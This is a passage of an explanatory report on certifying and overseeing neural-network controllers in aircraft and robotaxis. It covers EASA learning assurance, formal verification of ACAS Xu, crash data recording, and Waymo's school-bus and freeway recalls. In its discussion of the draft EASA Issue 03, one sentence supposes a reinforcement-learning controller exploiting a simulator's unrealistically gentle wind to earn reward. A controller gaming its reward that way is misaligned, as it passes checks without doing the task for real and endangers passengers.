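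Requirements on the data replace part of the missing detail. They cover where the data came from, how accurate they are, whether they represent the operating conditions and how people should label them. The labelling rules deserve as much scrutiny as written control rules. If the rules for a driving network do not specify how to label a person pushing a bicycle, annotators will probably choose different classes, and the network will learn the inconsistency.

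In conventional robustness testing, engineers concentrate on the limits written in the code. If a car brakes for obstacles closer than 30 metres, they test it at 29.9, 30 and 30.1. A network's behaviour can change anywhere, so EASA asks for two kinds of test. Stability tests add small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating conditions. Robustness tests use adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs outside the operating conditions, and adversarial inputs designed to cause an error.

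Tool qualification makes sense for a compiler because a faulty one can add errors that are not in the source code. EASA likewise asks developers to qualify the training environment if they want to rely on it as evidence. But even a bug-free training program will produce a network that brakes for shadows if the training data contain that pattern. Developers should probably put more effort into qualifying the test-scoring software, since a bug that counted missed obstacles as detected would make all later evidence unreliable.

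Redundancy loses the most value of the four practices. Separately trained networks often make the same errors, and it is very hard to show that a particular pair does not. Suppose each of two networks fails once in 100,000 hours, and a developer claims that both fail together only once in a billion hours. The claim holds only if the second network also fails in at most one in 10,000 of the first network's failures. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failures of the first network, none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant versions of conventional software.

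Aircraft designers can normally assign redundant components a lower assurance level than the function they jointly perform. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component.

### What breaks

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires engineers to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. Code with no matching requirement may do something nobody intended. This check finds very little in a neural network because the code is mostly loops that multiply and add, and it could be identical in a network that detects runways and one that identifies cats. The two networks would differ in their learned numbers, which SAE International and EUROCAE describe as not directly traceable to functional needs.

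Code coverage fails for a related reason. At Level A, the hand-written braking rule from the earlier example needs at least three tests. A network that has learned the same rule performs all its multiplications on every image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. If that test uses an image of a truck 10 metres away, it doesn't show how the network responds to one at 29 metres.

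Some researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's neurons become strongly active during testing. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) were sceptical that raising this count leads to better tests. Coverage of the operating conditions is a better substitute, because it at least refers to situations the machine will meet.

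A reviewer could have discovered that MCAS used one sensor by reading its code, but nobody can find an equivalent flaw by reading a network's weights. EASA instead asks for detailed technical explanations for engineers and investigators, and brief, timely ones for pilots. One common tool is a heatmap of the pixels that most affected an output. It can reveal that a runway detector was responding to a nearby road, but not what the network will do when the road is absent. EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a network's behavior, and in those cases it expects other measures to reduce the remaining risk.

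### Learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's replacement for the parts of software assurance that no longer work. It consists of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and to show that the result meets its requirements and works on new data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W:

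1. Developers define the operating conditions and the requirements, including those for the data.
2. They collect, label and check the data, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They train candidate networks on the training set and use the validation set to choose among them. They record the settings and show that the process is reproducible.
4. They measure the chosen network on the test set and check its stability and robustness.
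5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify that its behaviour has not changed.
6. They check that the data and tests covered all the operating conditions.

If developers change the network after step 4, they may need a new test set. A team that tries 20 networks on the same test set and keeps the best will probably report a score that is too good.

The hardest objective is generalisation, which means performing as well on new data as on the data used in development. EASA asks for a numerical bound on the difference, and gives a classical formula as an example:

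gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how complex a pattern this type of network can fit. For neural networks, d tends to grow with the number of adjustable values. With a d of one million, ten million examples and a δ of 5%, the gap is 0.55. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training data might be wrong on up to 56% of new data, so the bound is useless. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks.

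A separate test set gives a much tighter bound, which does not depend on the size of the network. If a network makes no errors on 100,000 independent test images, its error rate is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. At ten images a second, the network processes 36,000 images an hour, so the bound still allows about one error an hour. Most single errors do no harm, because the controller combines many images, but errors in consecutive images are rarely independent. The bound also assumes that the test images represent what the aircraft will encounter.

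Developers can check simple properties such as altitude or image brightness with standard statistical tests. EASA cautions that these tests may be too shallow for images, whose content varies in far more ways. MLEAP, EASA's research project on approving machine learning, looked for more concrete methods.

Implementation checks receive less attention than training, but they can catch errors introduced after it. Developers often train a network on powerful computers and then simplify it to fit an aircraft's hardware, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. If the network reports a runway when its score exceeds 0.5, rounding a score of 0.5003 down to 0.4998 reverses the decision. EASA therefore asks developers to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted network. It also notes that graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks, need guidance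 that does not yet exist.

Learning assurance is a sensible replacement for tracing and coverage, but it does not give the same confidence. Those practices can reveal that something is missing from a program, while checking the data can reveal missing data only for conditions that somebody has listed.

### Mathematical proofs about networks

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input within a stated range. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons that compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, a + b − 0.5). Its output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. Input a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, b ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, and the output must never fall below −0.2.

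The first neuron must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The output therefore cannot fall below 0.1 − 0.4, or −0.3, but this limit is too low to prove the requirement. The estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that the first neuron can be at its lowest while the second is at its highest. If the verifier splits the range of a at 0.5 and repeats the calculation for each half, it gets a lower limit of −0.2 both times, which proves the requirement for every possible input.

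The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing the range of each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, while dividing the range of each of 1,000 pixels into two gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Better methods split only where necessary and track how neurons depend on one another.

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. An early version stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had only five inputs and 300 neurons, but some proof attempts still ran out of time.

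A proof about one advisory does not show that an aircraft following a series of advisories will avoid a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the complete control loop. They found cases in which the aircraft collided, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advisories and an intruder flying in a straight line.

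Verification tools have since handled much larger networks. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, by Müller, Brix and colleagues, describes a 2022 competition that included an image classifier with more than 100 million parameters. But the tools were checking how it responded to small changes in the pixels of particular images. A proof that slight noise will not change the result for one photograph of a pedestrian does not cover other photographs. EASA considers formal methods promising but so far limited to such local checks.

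Writing the specification is a more fundamental problem than scaling verification to larger networks. ACAS Xu's inputs were distances, angles and speeds, so researchers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a formula, but nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a pedestrian. Faster verifiers will therefore help much more with networks that take in a few physical quantities than with those that take in camera images.

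Proofs about a neural network can also fail to hold on the computer that runs it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) shows that rounding can produce errors that a verifier has supposedly ruled out. This is another reason for the implementation checks in learning assurance.

### What the regulators and standards accept

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system can act by itself while a person supervises and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved at all. These levels are separate from SAE's levels for cars and from software levels A to D.

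| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, guidance only | Levels 1 and 2, mostly supervised learning |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025, not yet adopted | General rules for trustworthy AI |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning, up to software Level C |

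Issue 02 excludes components trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, from software Levels A and B. It allows components trained by unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at Level D.

NPA 2025-07 begins turning the guidance into rules. EASA says it is meant to apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

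The draft Issue 03, on which EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August, is the most ambitious of the documents. In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and is rewarded for good results, so the simulator and the reward become part of the evidence. A controller rewarded for smooth flying may learn to exploit a simulator's unrealistically gentle wind, and checking labelled data would not reveal this.

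ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, should eventually serve both European and American regulators, as DO-178C does. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but *WG-114*, the working group's page at the European standards body EUROCAE, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the FAA instead favours existing certification processes except where they are clearly insufficient, and starts with low-risk projects. In one of these, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complied with the rules. The function was at Level D, and pilots could ignore its advice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine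 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report, expresses less confidence in existing processes and recommends new standards written for AI.

The two regulators also disagree about evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 focuses too much on the development process and not enough on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

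The FAA's concern is well founded, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But testing cannot confirm failure rates as low as critical functions require. The 300,000 hours of testing needed at Level C would be expensive but possible. The common ceiling at Level C is therefore reasonable for now, because it is close to the point where direct measurement stops being practical.

The road-vehicle standards have no such ceiling. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends two standards, one for faults in electronics and software and one for hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera being unable to see in fog. Like learning assurance, it covers safety requirements, data and testing, and it requires a safety case for the AI component. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists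 many hazards that the safety case should address, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance.

The result looks inconsistent, because EASA would not yet accept a neural network in a function whose failure could destroy an aircraft, but networks already drive robotaxis at speeds that can kill. Some of the difference is defensible, since a car can usually stop and only has to drive better than a human. The rest is due to US federal law, under which car makers certify their own vehicles and neither road standard is required.

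### Whether networks should control critical functions

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the most cautious position in aviation. According to *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade article on the EASA proposal, the association wants people to remain the only decision-makers and rejects "black box" systems in safety-critical roles. The second demand is easier to defend, because a rule that only people may decide would also exclude existing stall protections and Auto GCAS.

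In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that traditional assurance requires an almost complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore trust the network as little as possible and guard it with something close to the runtime monitors described earlier, though they admit that a guard often needs machine learning too.

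Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, regard the cruising-altitude project as evidence that networks can pass existing certification processes if applicants supply enough supporting data. The project supports this claim for networks that give advice a pilot can ignore, but a Level D approval is weak evidence that networks in flight controls could also pass.

ACAS Xu is a better case for critical uses. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) proposed using the small networks only where a verifier could confirm their advice, and parts of the original table elsewhere. The table is a complete specification, so engineers can check the network against it everywhere.

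Which side is right therefore depends on whether engineers can specify the correct output independently of the network. If they can, as with ACAS Xu, regulators should eventually be willing to certify such networks above Level C, because proofs can replace most of the evidence that tracing and coverage provide. Bloomfield and Rushby have the better argument for networks whose correct output can't be specified this way, such as those that detect pedestrians or runway obstacles in camera images. Such a network should advise a person or work under a monitor whenever an adequate monitor exists. No monitor covers every hazard of driving in traffic, so regulators have to decide whether measured performance against human drivers is enough.

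EASA intends to revisit its limits as experience accumulates. Airlines could gather some of that experience without risk by running a network in the background, with no control over the aircraft, and recording when it would have made a dangerous error. If nobody retrained the network in the meantime, the fleet of 5,000 airliners in the earlier example would take two years to reach the 30 million hours needed for a hazardous function, and 200 years to reach the hours needed for a catastrophic one.

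## Recording, investigating and updating learned controllers in service

A background trial can reveal a network's dangerous errors only if the aircraft records enough data to reconstruct each situation. Investigators need the same data after an accident, and developers need it to check whether an update has removed the fault.

### What the record has to contain

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
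| Sensor inputs exactly as the network received them | Running the network again on the same scene |
| Model version, settings and map | Testing the controller that was in use |
| Internal estimates, such as object positions and planned paths | Locating the error within the control loop |
| Commands and the vehicle's response | Separating a bad decision from a faulty brake |
| Alerts and displays | Establishing what a driver or pilot could have known |
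| Human actions, including replies from remote staff | Establishing who was in control |

All these records need timestamps from one clock. At 74.7 mph, a car covers 17 metres in half a second. If the camera log and the brake log are out of sync by half a second, an investigator cannot tell how far away the obstacle was when the brakes came on, and may not be able to tell whether an alert came before the driver's response.

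The sensor inputs take up by far the most space. Eight cameras that each produce 30 two-megapixel colour images a second generate about 1.4 gigabytes a second, or 43 gigabytes in half a minute. Compression greatly reduces this, but it also changes the pixels, and a network may respond differently to the changed image. A practical recorder keeps the last minute or so of data, overwriting anything older, and saves it permanently when triggered. Airbag deployment alone is a poor trigger because it misses failures without a collision, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus. Hard braking, sensor disagreement and requests for remote help should also trigger a save.

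### Replay, altered inputs and older versions

Engineers can check whether a record is complete by running the same version of the network on the recorded inputs. If the replay reproduces the logged commands, the record is probably complete. If it doesn't, the record is probably missing something, such as the contents of the network's memory when the recording began, although small differences can also arise because processors round numbers differently.

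Engineers can then change one input at a time. Suppose a car failed to brake for a white truck at dusk. Engineers might brighten the images, erase the truck's trailer or blank out the radar, and rerun the network after each change. If the network brakes when the images are brighter, low light probably contributed to the failure. But an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be responding to the editing instead. The recording also stops being valid once the network issues a different command, because a car that had braked earlier would have received different images from then on. Engineers need a simulator to find out whether the car would have stopped in time.

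Investigators can also run the recording through older versions of the network. If the failure persists in every release after it first appears, they can find the release that introduced it among 16 candidates in four runs, by halving the list each time. They can then examine what changed in the data and code between that release and the one before.

None of these tests produces a written reason for the network's choice. In the truck example, the network may have missed the truck, misjudged its distance or classified it as an overhead sign. More tests can rule out some of these explanations, but the result is still a list of conditions that change the output. In Tempe, by contrast, investigators could tell from Uber's design that the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its class changed. Reports on learned controllers will more often contain findings such as "from version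 12 onwards, the car did not brake in this scene below a certain brightness". Such a finding is still enough to support a safety recommendation.

### What the BlueCruise cars recorded

Current cars fall well short of this standard. The NTSB's report on the two BlueCruise crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), found that no US rule requires manufacturers to record whether partial automation was on. Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 seconds to 20, but the rule still covers only basic data such as speed.

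Ford recorded more than the law required, but with large gaps. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing from the crash, and the NTSB could not determine why. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage shows its hazard lights flashing after the crash. The data the car sent to Ford over the mobile network stopped 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, the module worked but was designed to save only the two seconds before a crash, with very low-resolution images. Neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined whether BlueCruise was on without help from Ford, which needed a special tool from a supplier to read the data.

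The NTSB asked for recording requirements in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned to propose some, then dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In practice, this record covers most of what partial automation does.

The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require a record of at least whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. That would establish who was supposed to be driving, but investigators would also need the sensor inputs and the model version to replay what the system did. Storing those for every car would be expensive. Robotaxi companies already collect much of this data for development, so regulators could reasonably require them to store it first.

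### How crashes reach the regulator

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash, but a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when the NTSB asked about it.

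From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which is how Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents. The NTSB's percentages imply that Tesla's share falls to a little over half when all manufacturers' incidents learned of this way are excluded. Tesla may also have more crashes, but determining that from the database would require knowing how many miles each company's cars drove with the system on. For now, manufacturers with poor data transmission look safer than those with good transmission, which gives them an incentive not to improve it. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require automatic crash notification in all new cars with partial automation.

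Cruise's failure was different because the company had the data. The day after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise staff met regulators and tried to show them a video of the whole event. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. The law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. In 2024, Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. After a serious crash, regulators should therefore receive the recording as well as the company's summary.

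Crash reports also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on one media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

### One fix in service: Waymo and school buses

Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a defect that appeared after an August 2025 software release with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

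| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo's own monitoring detects |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | All affected vehicles receive it |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a wrong answer from a remote worker |
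| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

The fix made Waymo's vehicles prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions. On 24 November, NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked the company whether it had a fix and whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the Austin school district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had documented 19 violations. Waymo replied publicly that its updates were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

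NHTSA's new query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A query is a set of questions, and NHTSA has not found that the fix failed.

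The fact that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the next 30 school weeks. Then 60% came afterwards, even though the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 1. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA withholds the total from its public summary.

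Still, a recall is supposed to end a defect, and the Austin incident suggests one way this fix could have worked but not been enough. Waymo corrected the priority between two goals, but replaying the September incidents on the new software would not have revealed that a remote worker's wrong answer could also send a car past a bus. Companies should therefore judge such a fix by whether cars still pass stopped buses for any reason, and should keep counting these cases for at least a full school year.

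### Why updates break things that worked

Retraining a learned controller can cause a regression, which is a new fault in something that used to work. Hand-written software has regressions too, but a programmer who edits the braking rule usually doesn't change the steering rule. Retraining can adjust all of a network's parameters at once, so an update that improves driving on wet roads may also change how the vehicle responds to school buses.

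An overall score can hide this. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the retrained one fails 80. If retraining fixed 50 of the old failures, the new version also fails 30 scenes the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) called these "negative flips" and reduced them by penalising the new network for departing from the old one on examples the old one got right. The penalty didn't remove them all, so developers still have to check the new failures one by one.

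Developers usually run a new version on a library of recorded and simulated scenes, then on test vehicles, then on a small part of the fleet, and only then on the rest. A small release tends to expose common faults but miss rare ones. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, while its cars drove some 14 million miles, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had put the August software on 5% of its fleet, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and taken 12 weeks, on average, to receive a citation. Automatic monitoring would shorten the wait because it can find incidents that police never see.

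A targeted test could catch such a fault before release, but only if it requires the car to stay stopped until the bus's lights go off and its arm folds in. The Waymos often slowed down or stopped for the bus and then set off too early. Both the old software and the new would have passed a simulated test that ended when the car stopped.

### Restricting the service when a fix fails

Waymo's freeway driving has had a similar history. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo again reported that its software had the wrong priorities, giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, and said that it sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone at all. The company restricted freeway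 driving, updated the software and resumed service on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (CarScoops, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways.

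That remedy is crude, but it works even if no one understands the network, and engineers can verify it with a map. Waymo should probably have done the same on school routes in November 2025, at least during the hours when buses were picking up and dropping off children. Some rides would have been slower or cancelled as a result.

### The A320 reversal

Airlines responded faster to a software problem in late 2025, by reinstalling an earlier version. On 30 October, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. It diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive that required airlines to modify or replace the affected computers, which control the elevators and ailerons, before the next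 flight.

About 6,000 aircraft were involved. For most of them, mechanics reinstalled the previous version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix. EASA's directive described the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, doubted that the Sun was responsible, because solar radiation had been unremarkable that day. He suggested a cosmic ray instead.

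The hazard applies equally to neural networks, because radiation can flip a bit in any computer's memory. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a stored value of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most flips change the value far less. Periodically checking the stored numbers against a known checksum can detect both large and small changes.

Restoring an earlier version of a network is just as easy, provided the developer has kept it together with the maps and settings it worked with. Waymo could in principle have restored its earlier prediction method when the school bus incidents began. Waymo took 56 days from the first known incident to finish installing a fix, whereas the airlines had nearly finished theirs 32 days after the JetBlue flight, even though mechanics had to visit each aircraft. But restoring an older version also brings back any faults the newer one had corrected.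 Before every release, developers should therefore decide which version they would return to and test that the rest of the system still works with it.

### A good average and a serious defect

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, CarScoops notes. When the company announced the school bus recall, it also cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

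Peer-reviewed research supports the general claim. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries. The second figure is based on very few crashes, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%. Waymo's own staff did the study, so independent replication would be valuable, but modest errors in the human figures could not explain such large differences.

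The study's data come from surface streets and end in January 2025, so they don't cover the August release or closed freeway lanes. Any fleet average has a similar weakness, because it combines data from many past software versions.

Averages can also hide conditions in which the machine does worse. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk and about twice as high in turns. These ratios are rough because the data included cars with human supervisors and lacked mileage for each condition, and may not apply to current robotaxis.

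A driverless fleet can have a low average injury rate and still have a serious defect. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over some distance and the fleet injures 8, not counting school bus incidents. Over the same distance, the fleet illegally passes 200 stopped school buses, and each pass has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a child. That adds 0.2 expected injuries, for a total of 8.2, which is still about 92% fewer than human drivers would cause. The fleet's injury rate would hardly change if the company fixed the defect or let the number of illegal passes double.

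The defect still deserves a recall because it endangers children crossing where the law requires traffic to stop, and every car with the same software has it. Waymo can reasonably point out that people pass stopped school buses too, as five human drivers did in the Austin incident. To compare the two fairly, regulators would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered and how many they passed, along with the same figures for human drivers. Stop-arm cameras could supply much of this data. The comparison will matter more as the fleet grows, because if Waymo reaches 20,000 vehicles with the same fault rate per mile, its cars will pass about five times as many stopped buses as they do now.
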